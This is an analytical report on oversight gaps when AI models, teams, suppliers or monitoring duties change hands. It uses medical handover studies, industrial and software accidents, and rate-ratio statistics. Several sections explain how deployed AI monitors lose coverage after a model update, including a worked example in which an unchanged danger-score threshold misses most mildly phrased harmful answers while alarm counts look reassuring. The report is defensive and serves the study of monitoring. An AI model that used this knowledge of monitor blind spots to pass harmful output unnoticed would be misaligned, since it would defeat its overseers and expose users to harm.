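# Oversight gaps during handovers of AI systems, teams and monitoring responsibilities

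## What is handed over, and what would show that failures cluster

Organisations that deploy AI systems usually watch them. A company that runs a chatbot may have staff who read user complaints, software that scans answers for dangerous content, and an engineer on call who can take the service down. A monitor is any person or program that watches a deployed system's behaviour and raises alerts. Monitors have to fit the system they watch, and somebody has to act on their alerts. Both conditions can lapse when a company replaces a model with a newer version, reorganises its safety team, changes supplier or loses a leader. The result may be an oversight gap, a period or area in which a failure would go unnoticed, or in which nobody has both the duty and the power to act on it.

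Doctors and software engineers commonly treat handovers as dangerous. To test whether AI failures cluster around them, one could compare the rate of AI safety failures shortly after handovers with the rate at other times, but nobody seems to have published that comparison. Most of the evidence comes from neighbouring fields, where people have been counting failures for longer. Using it requires knowing what a handover is and what sort of count would show clustering.

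### Information, authority and accountability

Much of the vocabulary of handovers comes from hospitals, where one shift passes its patients to the next, but medical definitions differ on what is transferred. *Principles for handover* (Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care, 2019) gives a widely used definition, with roots in guidance from 2004 and 2006: the transfer of professional responsibility and accountability for a patient's care, temporarily or permanently. *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* (Huber, Moyano and Blondon, 2024) describes a transfer of information and accountability. *What every intensivist should know about handovers in the intensive care unit* quotes a definition that separates control, which moves when a patient goes from the operating room to intensive care, from responsibility, which moves when the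 night team takes over. The fullest definition is in *Tool: Handoff*, a training page from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, which lists information, authority and responsibility together.

In AI, a handover is the transfer of a system, or of the duty to monitor it, from one version, person, team or supplier to another. A complete handover transfers the knowledge the incoming side needs, the permission and technical means to act, and accountability for the outcome. Any one of these can be missing even when the other two are transferred.

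Suppose an engineer takes over the alerts for a customer-service chatbot. She has permission to shut it down and her name is on the rota. Her predecessor had raised the threshold on one alert to quiet a noisy test, a change meant to last a few days, and forgot to tell her. Only that information is missing from the handover, but the alert stays silent for months. Cooper and Kamdar (2010), in *Tacit Handover, Overt Mishap*, discuss a similar hospital case. A drain had stuck in a patient's spine, and the written plan was to remove it under general anaesthesia. An anaesthetist arriving for the night asked whether she could take the case, and the head anaesthetist said only yes. The night anaesthetist pulled at the drain while the patient was awake, and it broke, leaving a piece in the spinal canal that a surgeon had to remove.

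Handovers can lose a lot of information even when both sides are trying. Huber and colleagues had thirty doctors in Geneva hand over patients in a simulation, then compared what they said with a list agreed on by three senior doctors. On average, the doctors passed on about 52% of the expected content, and experienced supervisors did no better than residents. The list was a matter of judgement, so the exact percentage matters less than the fact that the shortfall was large.

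A new team lacks the authority to act on a failure if it inherits the dashboards, the documentation and the blame, but the old team still holds the account that can perform a rollback (a return to the previous version). The new team can see the failure but can only report it. This problem came up in workshops that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held in 2025. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) records one participant's question: "If anything is found, who can act on it?"

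A handover can leave no one accountable even when everything else is in place. After a reorganisation, two teams can both be able to read the alerts and take the model offline, but each believes that the other answers at night. AHRQ's rule for preventing this is that the sender remains accountable until the receiver knows of the transfer. Google applies much the same rule to software outages. Its *Managing Incidents* tells the outgoing incident commander to say "You're now the incident commander, okay?" and stay on the call until the other person firmly acknowledges it.

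### Five kinds of handover

Replacing the **model version** is probably the most routine kind of handover. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing AI in businesses, says that providers usually retire a version twelve to eighteen months after general release, and that they don't always publish a list of changes when they update hosted models. The hospital analogy is weakest here because a model replacement has no equivalent of the departing doctor who can answer questions. What people know about the old version's behavior is in their heads and their documents, and some of it is wrong about the new version.

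In a handover between **teams**, the system may stay the same while the people around it change because departments merge, a group is dissolved or staff resign one by one. Gradual resignations are hard to study because the handover has no single date.

A change of **supplier** can move legal accountability as well as technology. Under the EU's AI Act, as summarised on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, a company that rebrands or substantially modifies a high-risk AI system becomes its provider, the party with the main legal duties. This can happen without any change in monitoring. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) examines a hypothetical targeting system and finds that retraining or replacing its model raises the question of who is responsible for monitoring it after deployment. Because the rules are scattered across many supplementary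 documents, a purchasing team may approve a major model change as an ordinary software update.

A **leader's** departure can leave the technology and most of the staff in place, but it changes who can order a halt, how readily that person would do it, and which informal promises anyone still feels bound by.

Finally, the **monitoring duty** alone can pass from one party to another, for instance from the developer to the customer, or from human reviewers to an automated filter. Rao and colleagues report that participants in the NIST workshops still treated "who is responsible for monitoring?" as an open question. It is hard to say when the duty passed if nobody clearly held it before.

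Real handovers often combine these kinds. A new supplier normally brings a new model and may bring a new division of monitoring work. Anyone counting handover time has to treat overlapping days as one period, or they could count the same week three times.

### From a share of failures to a rate ratio

Claims about risky handovers often cite a share of failures. Google is often quoted as saying that changes cause about 70% of outages, and Huber and colleagues repeat a claim that poor hand-offs account for 80% of serious medical errors. Even if these figures are correct, they don't show that failures cluster around changes or hand-offs unless we also know what share of the total time at risk falls in those periods.

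An invented example shows why. An AI service has 100 incidents in a year, and 70 of them fall in the seven days after some change. Those seven days are the transition window, the fixed stretch of time around a handover in which one counts failures. The useful quantity is the rate ratio:

rate ratio = (failures inside ÷ time inside) ÷ (failures outside ÷ time outside)

If 70 of a year's 100 incidents fall in the windows after a change, whether incidents cluster there depends on how much of the year the windows cover. If they cover 10%, the annual rate is 70 ÷ 0.1, or 700 incidents, inside the windows and 30 ÷ 0.9, or about 33, outside them, a ratio of 21. If they cover 70%, both rates are 100 and the ratio is 1, so incidents are no more common after a change than at any other time.

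| Share of the year inside windows | Separate changes needed, roughly | Incidents per year of time inside | Incidents per year of time outside | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 700 | 33 | 21 |
| 25% | 13 | 280 | 40 | 7 |
| 50% | 26 | 140 | 60 | 2.3 |
| 70% | 37 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 90% | 47 | 78 | 300 | 0.26 |

In the bottom row, the same 70 incidents would be evidence that the weeks after a change are unusually safe. A team that releases something every week is always inside a window, so the ratio can't be calculated for it. This is a practical problem for AI, where changes accumulate quickly. *AI Assurance* describes applications in which one user question triggers several separate model calls, including a safety check, a query rewrite and a formatting step. If an application relied on five models and each changed once a year on its own date, model changes alone would put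 35 days, nearly 10% of the year, inside transition windows.

It can also be better to measure failures per request than per unit of time. If traffic doubles in the week after a launch because people want to try the new model, there are twice as many opportunities to fail, and the ratio in the 10% example is 10.5 per request instead of 21.

Drug-safety researchers have worked on this kind of comparison for decades. *Core Concepts* (Bots, Brown and colleagues, 2025) reviews designs that compare periods within the same person, such as the weeks after a vaccination with that person's other weeks. Stable characteristics, such as genes, then don't distort the comparison. The equivalent for AI would compare each service with itself at different times, so that a badly built service that also changes often does not distort the result. The statistical model accounts for periods of unequal length,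 as the division by time does above.

AI data often cannot meet the method's requirements. The effect under study should be short-lived, though the change itself may be permanent, as a vaccination is. Both the change and the failure need accurate dates, since an error in either can put a failure in the wrong window. *Silent Updates* (2026) examines whether outsiders can tell when a deployed model changed; where they cannot, they cannot define the windows. A fault that takes a month to surface falls outside a seven-day window and lowers the ratio, which is one reason Bots and colleagues list varying the window lengths among the usual checks. The ratio also does not measure absolute risk, since twenty-one times a very small risk may still be small.

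### What else can raise the ratio

Suppose somebody does all this properly and finds a ratio of 21. The handovers may still not have caused the extra failures.

One alternative explanation is detection bias, which means finding more failures in a period because people look harder then. In the week after a model launch, engineers watch dashboards closely, users compare notes and journalists try to make the model fail. They would find more failures even if no more had occurred. *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes* (Núñez and Matthews, 2025) gives the example of statins and diabetes. People who start on statins may see doctors more often, get more blood tests, and so be diagnosed more often with diabetes that others have without knowing it. The paper ranks outcomes by how prone they are to this bias. Deaths from any cause are not affected, and mild complaints such as headaches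 are the most exposed. By analogy, a total outage of an AI service is hard to miss in any week, while noticing a slightly manipulative answer depends heavily on who is reading. Public AI incident records have a further bias because, as a participant told Rao and colleagues, the incidents in them depend so much on news coverage, which new models attract.

Whoever takes over can also find faults that predate the handover. The *Summary Table of Intraoperative Handoff Studies* includes a 1982 review of 1,089 reports of preventable errors and failures in anaesthesia. In 28 incidents an anaesthesia provider discovered and corrected an error, and in 10 the relief of one provider by another was linked to an error. An analyst who dated errors by when they were discovered would wrongly attribute those 28 to the handover that led to their correction.

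Núñez and Matthews recommend checking a negative control outcome, which is something the change cannot plausibly affect but which people discover in the same way as the suspected failures. After a chatbot gets a new model, one could count user complaints about an untouched part of the app, such as the button that exports a conversation. If those rise too, users are probably just complaining more. Server crashes would be a poor control for subtly harmful answers, because crashes trigger an automatic alarm, while a human has to notice the answers. One can also check a period in which no effect is possible, such as the first two weeks after a covid vaccination, before antibodies have formed. For AI, that could be the days between the announcement of a new model and the actual switch, when the new model cannot be the cause of any rise in reports.

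The timing of excess failures after a handover gives some evidence about whether detection bias explains them. *Reply to Gumustepe, A.; Gumustepe, E. Comment on “Giordani et al.”* (2026) defends a study that found more cancer among Italian patients with inflammatory diseases. It argues that closer medical attention alone should produce an early excess that disappears once doctors have worked through the backlog, but this excess was still present in the fifth year. A lasting excess after a handover would likewise be evidence against detection bias as the whole explanation. An excess that fades is ambiguous, since a real handover effect should also fade as the new people learn the system.

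Failures can also cause the change, which is reverse causation. Companies replace models that misbehave and part with managers after a bad run, and the trouble may continue into the following weeks. The clearest case is a rollback, which almost by definition follows a failure, so a seven-day window starting at each rollback will contain trouble. In vaccine studies the effect tends to be the opposite, because people who have just been ill postpone the injection. Researchers often handle this by excluding a period before the injection from the comparison; one study of heart inflammation excluded 29 days. Bots and colleagues call such a period a "transition window", nearly the opposite of what the term means here, and warn that excluding days does not fully solve the problem. It also helps to plot failures by day before and after the change, because a rise that starts before the change shows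 that the trouble came first.

The remaining alternative explanation is that the new system itself is defective. For example, a new model version might give dangerous advice about medicine doses. A monitor catches it within minutes, and the on-call engineer, who knows the system and has the authority to roll it back, does so. The failure still falls inside the window and raises the ratio, although the oversight was faultless.

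### A new fault or weaker watching

A change can introduce a fault or weaken monitoring. Either can produce a high rate ratio, but only weaker monitoring is an oversight gap, and the two need different remedies. Better testing before release addresses new faults, but it doesn't help when a working model's alerts go to someone who has left.

*Recursive Governance* (2026) describes how a model update can weaken monitoring even when nothing is wrong with the new model. Its monitor compares an AI agent's written reasoning with a stored baseline of normal behaviour. When the provider releases a new model version, the reasoning may take a different shape even if the agent does its job just as well, and the baseline then describes a model that is no longer running. The monitor may raise false alarms or, worse, raise none and leave everyone with a false sense of coverage.

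Human monitors' knowledge can become outdated in the same way. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) point out in *Update Opacity* that people who work with an AI system learn over time when to trust it and where it tends to go wrong. After an update, they may still rely on what they learned about the old version. A doctor who has learned to double-check a diagnostic tool on one type of scan may keep checking those scans while the new version makes errors on another type. Their argument is conceptual, and they do not report how often this happens.

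Weaker monitoring after a handover can also lower the recorded rate ratio. Suppose ten failures occur every week, and monitors normally catch eight but catch only four in the week after a handover. The true rate ratio is 1 but the recorded ratio is 0.5, so the week with the worst oversight looks the safest. If outsiders uncover the missed failures a month later and the company logs them by date of discovery, those failures are counted outside the handover window, which lowers the recorded ratio further.

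An organisation with access to its own systems could distinguish new faults from weaker monitoring more directly than by counting incidents. It can look for new faults by running the same inputs through the old and new versions and having the same reviewers judge both sets of answers. It can test the monitoring by feeding the monitor a fixed set of known bad outputs before and after the handover, counting the alerts, and checking whether anyone responds. The set needs to include some failures typical of the new version, because otherwise a monitor that no longer suits the system could still pass. Outsiders can rarely run these tests, so their best clue is often how long a failure lasted before someone with the power to stop it did so.

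## Accident investigations and the explanations drawn from them

Official accident investigators can usually question the people involved, read the logs, and work out who knew what at each point, which outsiders studying an AI company cannot do. But they investigate only after a disaster, so their reports are better evidence of how an oversight gap arises than of how often one does. Of the five accidents described here, two are mainly about a shift change, two about new software, and one about a cut in the number of people watching. Only the accident involving the staffing cut included an automated system that made its own judgements about the world, so the other four can suggest how oversight of AI might fail, but not how often.

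### Two shift changes

On 6 July 1988, the Piper Alpha oil and gas platform in the North Sea exploded and burned, killing 167 people. The platform had two pumps, A and B, for condensate, a flammable liquid that separates out of natural gas. One ran while the other stood by. That day, operators had taken pump A out of service for maintenance. Under a separate permit, a maintenance crew had removed the valve that protected the pump from excess pressure and loosely fitted a metal plate over the open pipe. The crew had not finished the valve job when their shift ended. According to the Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005), a summary of the official inquiry, their supervisor suspended the permit until the next day and returned it to the control room without telling the operators how far the job had got.

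At the shift change the outgoing operators mentioned the pump but not the valve, and nobody had recorded the valve work in the logs. The night shift would have had difficulty discovering it on their own. *Piper Alpha* (Macleod and Richardson, 2018) explains that staff displayed suspended permits in the safety office, not the control room, and filed them by trade instead of by location. The valve's position on the pipe was about eight metres above the pump and fifteen metres to the side. At about 21:45 pump B stopped and would not restart. As far as the operators knew, pump A was intact and its maintenance had not begun, so they brought it back into service. Condensate escaped past the plate, and as little as 30 kilograms of it caused the first explosion.

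Oversight also failed on the neighbouring platforms, which shared pipelines with Piper Alpha. Their managers knew Piper Alpha was in trouble but not how badly, and assumed that somebody would tell them to shut down if they needed to. No instruction came, because the explosion had knocked out Piper Alpha's communications. The platforms kept producing for another 30 to 60 minutes, and oil from their lines flowed back into the fire. Macleod and Richardson think that stopping the oil sooner would probably have made a difference, but that nobody could have emptied the gas lines fast enough to matter.

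Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, had to rely largely on witnesses because most of the physical evidence had sunk, and he called this only the most likely sequence. The government's statement on his findings, in Hansard (1990), the record of the British parliament, gives the underlying causes as failures of communication and weaknesses in management control. An accident that killed a rigger on the platform in September 1987 had already exposed faults in both the permit system and the shift handover. A court fined the operator, Occidental, but the faults remained.

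The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005 killed 15 people and injured 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) traces it to a 170-foot tower that operators were refilling after a month's shutdown. The tower's level gauge covered only a five-foot span near the bottom, so it could not show a level above about nine feet. During the night the lead operator filled the tower to the top of the gauge's range, which was common practice, and stopped so that the day shift could continue. A backup alarm should have sounded by then but did not, and nobody noticed. The lead operator went home about an hour early. The logbook entry for the night's work was "ISOM: Brought in some raff to unit, to pack raff with," where "ISOM" is the unit and "raff" is the liquid.

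The day operator read this and talked to the night operator at the main control desk, who had not filled the tower and could add little. The one supervisor who knew the unit well arrived more than an hour late and spoke to nobody from the night shift. A morning meeting had ended with the understanding that the unit would not start that day, because the storage tanks were thought to be full, but nobody told the crew, who resumed filling just before ten. The outlet valve was closed after a muddled conversation about which product to hold back. At 10:47 the supervisor left for a family emergency. The other supervisor on duty had almost no experience of the unit and was busy next door, and the Board found it unclear who was in charge of the unit from then on. By 13:04 the liquid stood at 158 feet while the gauge showed 7.9 feet and falling, and the overflow ignited sixteen minutes later.

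The day operator was also watching two other units. BP estimated that routine work on the three units took 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift, not counting start-ups. The company had merged two control-desk jobs into one in 1999. Its later reviews called for a second operator during start-ups, but managers did not adopt that practice for this part of the unit.

The refinery's management also changed often, with nine plant managers from 1997 onwards, five of them between 2001 and 2003. Weeks before the explosion, consultants told its leaders that they had never seen an organisation with so many leadership changes in so short a time. This turnover may explain why a 2001 proposal, which had a deadline of December 2001, was still open when the Board wrote its report. The proposal was to assign a supervisor to every planned start-up, and it may have lapsed when the people who committed to it left.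 However, BP was cutting budgets in the same years, and a shortage of money would explain the unfinished safety task just as well. The effect of the turnover is a matter of judgement, unlike the Board's account of the morning, which rests on logs, instrument data and interviews.

### New software, and alerts that nobody owned

Staff at Knight Capital, a large US stockbroker, had the information they needed in their inboxes, whereas the people on duty on the platform and at the refinery never received it. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US securities regulator, describes how the firm prepared its order-routing software for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August 2012. The new code was meant to replace a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had never deleted. To switch on the new function,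 Knight's programmers reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter that signalled to Power Peg when an order was complete, without retesting Power Peg afterwards.

From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time, and a technician missed one of the eight. No procedure required a second person to check. On the morning of 1 August, before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent a group of employees 97 e-mails that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not generally read them.

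When trading began, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg, which without its counter had nothing to make it stop buying or selling. In about 45 minutes the router turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million. Senior staff could see an enormous position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but nobody had connected that limit to an automatic stop. The technicians also had no clear guidance on when to disconnect the router.

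Knight's staff looked for the fault while the system was still trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers then started running Power Peg too. Rolling back is a common remedy for a bad release, but here the old version was dangerous. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings. This accident is probably the closest of the five to replacing a version of an AI model. The new code was sound, and the trouble came from an incomplete installation, an old component that nobody had retested, and warnings that nobody was assigned to read.

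The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had a similar problem after it adopted a commercial patient-record system from Cerner, which Oracle later bought, starting with a hospital in Spokane, Washington. VA OIG's *The New Electronic Health Record’s Unknown Queue Caused Multiple Events* (2022), a report by the department's inspector general, describes orders that never reached the people who should have carried them out. The software sent them to a holding area, the "unknown queue", without alerting the doctors who had placed them. Fierce Healthcare's *Patient safety issues with VA Cerner EHR caused harm to veterans* puts the number at more than 11,000, including orders for laboratory work and specialist care.

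A doctor who orders a test normally assumes that someone will do it, so a missing result can look like an ordinary delay. Staff did notice the problem, and filed a trouble ticket four days after the launch, according to *Roughly 150 Patients Harmed by Flaw in the New VA Medical Records* (2022). The hospital then set up a process for cancelling and re-entering each lost order, but only employees of the supplier, Cerner, could see the queue, so the hospital staff treating the patients could not see the orders.

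Reviewers later identified 149 cases of harm, which TechTarget's *OIG Report Finds Oracle Cerner VA EHR Has Put Patient Safety at* breaks down as 2 major, 52 moderate and 95 minor. The inspector general found the term "unknown queue" on Cerner's user help forum as far back as 2014, yet Cerner did not tell the VA's users about the queue, according to the summary in GovForum's *The New Electronic Health Record’s Unknown Queue Caused Multiple Events*. In May 2022 the queue held more than 200 orders, and VA OIG (2022) warned that every hospital adopting the system would need staff to keep checking it. The change of supplier had therefore created a permanent monitoring task that no one at the hospital had been assigned on launch day. This case does not show whether new record systems harm patients on average, which would require comparisons across many hospitals.

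### One operator instead of two

On 18 March 2018 a test car from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. This accident bears most directly on AI oversight, because an automated system was driving and a person sat behind the wheel to monitor it. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was travelling at 45 miles an hour.

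The Uber car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was more than 100 metres ahead. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* explains that the car did not brake because its software kept changing its classification of her, from vehicle to bicycle to unknown object. With each change, the software treated her as a new object and discarded her earlier path, so it could not tell that she was crossing in front of the car. Volvo had built automatic emergency braking into the car, but it was switched off because its radar might have interfered with Uber's sensors.

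That left the operator as the only safeguard. Transport Topics (2019) reported from the board's hearing that she looked down 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. Her last glance down lasted five seconds and ended about one second before impact. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was her failure to watch the road and the driving system because she was visually distracted throughout the trip.

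Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, according to The Verge (2019). The Verge also reported that the division had no safety department, no dedicated safety manager and no plan setting out individual employees' safety responsibilities. A second operator might have seen the woman or told the first to look up, but nobody can know, and two people can also distract each other. After the cut, safety depended on one operator paying constant attention to a system that rarely required her to intervene, and no one else was in the car to notice when her attention lapsed.

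### Four explanations, and when each predicts trouble

Safety researchers have drawn several general, overlapping explanations from accidents like these. The explanations differ on when failures should happen, and that timing determines whether a count of failures after handovers would include them.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, uses the term **asynchronous evolution** for cases where one part of a system changes and the parts that control it do not change to match. She treats safety as a problem of control. A person or program that controls a process relies on a model of how that process works, and accidents become likely when the model is out of date.

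Piper Alpha is an example on a larger scale than the pump. Its designers built it to produce oil, and Occidental later added gas processing beside the control room. Macleod and Richardson say the company did not effectively revisit its worst-case scenario of a fire to account for explosions. A survivor interviewed in Flight Safety Australia's *Piper Alpha after 35 years* (2023) recalls that the control room had a firewall but no blast wall. Gas export began in December 1978, and the first explosion wrecked the control room almost ten years later. On this explanation, the danger starts with the change and lasts until somebody updates the controls, so a seven-day transition window would cover only the early part.

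**Latent conditions.** The psychologist James Reason pictured an organisation's defences as slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes, and an accident as the moment the holes line up. Latent conditions are weaknesses that exist before anything sets them off. In a passage that Flight Safety Australia quotes, Reason says they can arise during maintenance, testing and calibration, or when an organisation neglects emergency training.

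Piper Alpha had several such weaknesses. Staff kept its fire pumps on manual most of the time so that the intakes would not suck in divers, and after the explosion nobody could reach the pumps to start them. Two months earlier, tests had found about half the sprinkler heads in one module blocked. At Texas City, a window for checking the tower's level by eye had been too dirty to use for years. On this account, a handover is one of many disturbances that can expose an existing weakness, along with a broken pump or a sudden rise in traffic, and failures should cluster around all of them. But the explanation is too easy to apply after an accident, because every old organisation has faults like these and most of them never contribute to one.

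**Lost knowledge of who knows what.** A team can work well without everyone knowing everything, provided its members know whom to ask. Psychologists call this transactive memory. When someone leaves, the team loses what that person knew and may also lose any record that there was something to ask about. The day operator at Texas City had a small version of this problem when he asked the person who normally sat at his desk, although a different person, in another control room, had filled the tower. He could still have phoned someone that morning, but a new AI safety team that finds an unexplained exception in a content filter may have nobody to ask.

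On this explanation, the harm may come long after the departure, when somebody first needs the answer. The harm should also depend on who left and how many of their colleagues remain. The accident reports support this explanation only weakly, because they show what people did not know on the day of the accident, but it is much harder to show that a particular predecessor knew it and would have spoken up.

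**Each side thinks the other is responsible.** The managers on the platforms near Piper Alpha waited for an order to shut down. At Knight, 97 warnings went to a group, where each recipient could easily leave them to the others. At the VA, the supplier operated the queue and the hospital was answerable for the patients. Divided responsibility should make faults last longer, because nobody steps in, but it doesn't necessarily cause more of them. A study that counted incidents and ignored their duration could therefore miss the problem.

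### An old threshold on a new model

An example with invented numbers shows how asynchronous evolution could affect an AI monitor. Suppose a program gives every chatbot answer a danger score and raises an alarm when the score is above 1. The scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Harmful answers from the old model score 2 on average, so the threshold is one standard deviation below their average, and about 84% of them set off the alarm.

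The company then replaces the model but doesn't change the monitor. The new model's harmful answers are just as harmful but phrased more mildly. Their average score is 1, which is also the monitor's threshold, so the monitor catches 50% of them. Harmless answers from both models score −1 on average, two standard deviations below the threshold, so about 2.3% of them cause false alarms both before and after the switch.

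Out of 100,000 answers, of which 1,000 are harmful, the results are roughly as follows.

| Model and threshold | Harmful answers caught | Harmful answers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, threshold 1 | 841 | 159 | 2,252 |
| New model, threshold 1 | 500 | 500 | 2,252 |
| New model, threshold 0 | 841 | 159 | 15,707 |

The monitor now misses more than three times as many harmful answers, but the people reading the alarms have little reason to suspect it. False alarms, which make up most of their work, have not changed. Total alarms have fallen by about 11%, from 3,093 to 2,752, and a manager could easily conclude that the new model is safer. A test on stored harmful answers from the old model would not reveal the problem either, because the monitor would still catch 84% of those.

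Lowering the threshold to 0 restores the old detection rate, but it produces seven times as many false alarms. A team with the same number of reviewers probably could not read them all. Changing the setting is therefore not always enough, and the company may need a better monitor or more people.

A model swap can also help. If the new model's harmful answers scored 3 on average, the same monitor would catch about 98% of them. Even if the monitor caught only 50%, users would see fewer harmful answers than before as long as the new model produced fewer than about 317 for every 1,000 from the old one. The example therefore shows that detection can get much worse without any sign visible to the people in charge, not that new models are more dangerous.

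### When a newcomer sees more

Handovers can cause accidents, but they arguably also prevent them, because someone who arrives without the previous shift's assumptions may notice what the others have stopped seeing. Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, relies on this. Its *Shift handover* divides a handover into preparation by the people leaving, an exchange of information, and cross-checking by the people arriving, who look for mistakes as they take responsibility.

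The 1982 review of anaesthesia incidents discussed earlier somewhat supports the idea, since corrected errors outnumbered those linked to a relief. But the counts come from incidents that people happened to report and probably omit errors that the new anaesthetist also missed, so they don't show that relief does more good than harm.

Richard Cook, Marta Render and David Woods argued more broadly in the *British Medical Journal* in 2000 that medical care is full of gaps in continuity, such as shift changes and transfers between wards. Investigators usually find several of these gaps behind an accident, but gaps rarely lead to accidents because staff expect them and bridge them. They were describing the ordinary skill of clinicians more than any special advantage of newcomers. If they are right, an organisation that tries to be safe by minimising handovers may be working on the wrong problem,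 and could do better by learning how its staff already cope.

The VA case can be read as some evidence that newcomers help to expose faults. Users of the supplier's software had been mentioning an unknown queue since 2014, while hospital staff reported missing orders after using the system for four days. The staff reported the problem because they were losing orders, and their report did not solve it, but they did complain quickly, before they had learned to live with the fault.

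At Texas City, the day operator did not catch the problem when he took over, despite six years at the control board and four start-ups in the previous five years. He thought a gauge reading of 97% was normal because operators there routinely filled the tower that high. When the reading fell, he thought that was normal too, because the level usually dropped as the tower warmed up. The backup alarm was silent, which reassured him further. He had the same habits as the night shift and relied on the same faulty instruments. On Piper Alpha, the night shift would have had to go to another office, or up to another level, to discover that the valve was gone.

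The best evidence that a newcomer notices problems the previous person missed comes from operating theatres, possibly because a relief anaesthetist can see the patient, the drugs and the monitors. The comparison suggests that a team taking over an AI system would gain most by reading a sample of the system's answers, since a dashboard alone would show it only what the previous team saw.

### The handovers that went well

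All five accidents are well documented because they ended badly, and they are included here because a change or a handover played a part in them. They therefore cannot show how often similar handovers go well. They also cannot show what share of accidents involve a handover, because accidents that involved neither a change nor a handover were not considered.

Accident investigations leave out the many flawed handovers that no accident followed. Texas City's units normally ran on 12-hour shifts, with two shift changes a day, or about 3,650 in five years. Some of those must have involved a vague logbook entry or a late supervisor without leading to an explosion. On Piper Alpha, permits commonly lacked signatures, and supervisors often left them on a desk at the end of a shift instead of handing them over in person. These were bad practices, but the platform also ran this way on nights without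 an accident.

Finding that the handover before an accident was poor tells investigators little unless they know how good handovers were on days without an accident. Suppose, for illustration, that four in five ordinary handovers at such workplaces had a flaw an investigator would later call serious. Even if handovers had nothing to do with accidents, there would be about a one in three chance that five randomly chosen accidents all followed a flawed handover (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Investigators who know the outcome are also likely to judge a logbook entry more harshly than they would have the day before the accident.

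The U.S. Chemical Safety Board examined the 19 start-ups of the same part of the refinery over the previous five years and found that most had departed from the written procedures. In six of the start-ups, operators had let the temperature rise at more than 150°F an hour, three times the permitted rate. None led to a disaster on this scale. A practice that kills people once in twenty attempts is still extremely dangerous, but predicting an explosion each time operators ignored the procedure would nearly always have been wrong.

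Timing is also a difficulty, because a plant that works in shifts, like a software team that releases every week, has no period without handovers to use for comparison. Comparing the first two hours of each shift with the rest would count the Texas City explosion, which came more than seven hours after the day operator arrived, as an accident away from a handover, even though the poor handover was part of its cause.

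The Board's report includes one comparison that the accident stories lack, between incidents during start-ups and incidents during normal running. In 1996 Amoco, which owned the refinery before BP, analysed 15 years of its operations and concluded that incidents were ten times as likely during start-ups. Guidelines from the Center for Chemical Process Safety put the figure at five times, though it is unclear whether they compare rates or counts.

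A start-up differs from a handover, though, and has its own hazards. Temperatures and pressures are changing, operators do by hand what is normally automatic, and their workload rises. The tenfold figure therefore reflects both a more hazardous process and any change in monitoring, and it does not show how much each contributes. Amoco could calculate the figure because it had records of uneventful operations as well as incidents.

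## Outage counts and defect studies in software

Software companies record far more failures than refineries do, but they seldom publish anything about the changes that went well. They report what share of outages were triggered by changes, but rarely how much of the time a change was under way.

### The 70% figure

The best-known figure comes from the *Introduction* to *Site Reliability Engineering* (O'Reilly, 2016), a book by Google engineers on running large online services. It states that "roughly 70% of outages are due to changes in a live system". The chapter gives no sample, period or method, and doesn't estimate how much of the time a change was under way, which at Google may have been nearly always. It also uses "change" broadly, and in another passage counts a new type of user traffic as one.

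The book's 2018 companion volume has a more informative table. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* draws on thousands of post-mortems (written accounts of incidents) from 2010 to 2017. New software triggered 37% of the outages and new settings 31%, or 68% in total. The table lists only the top eight triggers, but their shares add up to exactly 100%, so Google may have left rarer triggers out of the total. If so, the true shares are somewhat lower.

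Google's post-mortem form records a root cause as well as a trigger. If someone installs a faulty program and the service goes down, the installation is the trigger and the fault is the root cause. The root causes differ considerably from the triggers. Software faults account for 41% of outages, failures in the development process for 20%, and deployment planning for less than 7%. A reader who saw only the root causes might underestimate the role of releases.

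The 70% figure is a claim about cause, so it is stronger than the earlier invented example, in which 70 of 100 incidents merely fell after a change. Suppose changes cause 70 of a year's 100 outages, always within the transition window, and the other 30 fall evenly over the year. The outage rate is then about 24 times as high inside the windows as outside them if the windows cover 10% of the year, and about 4 times as high if they cover 70%.

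Attributing causes is therefore the weak point. After an outage, engineers tend to look first for a recent change, and there is always one in a company that releases software all day. A change may also only expose a fault that had existed for years. Post-mortems don't record the outages that changes prevented.

### Cloud and AI services

Other cloud companies publish less about causes. *Leveraging LLMs for Structured Information Extraction and Analysis from Cloud Incident Reports* (Chu, Ilager and colleagues, 2026) uses 3,087 public reports from Amazon, Microsoft and Google covering 2016 to 2024. Amazon and Google did not disclose detailed root causes, so only Microsoft's 127 reports could be used to study them. Even for these, the best of six language models matched the human annotators' category of cause in only about 74% of the reports the annotators had labelled.

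Studies that assign causes disagree widely. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) attributes most cloud outages to configuration errors. *Does The Cloud Need Stabilizing?* (2018) cites a survey of 597 failure reports in which configuration problems accounted for 10% and bugs for 15%. Neither category shows whether anyone had recently changed anything, since a wrong setting can stay harmless for a long time until traffic rises.

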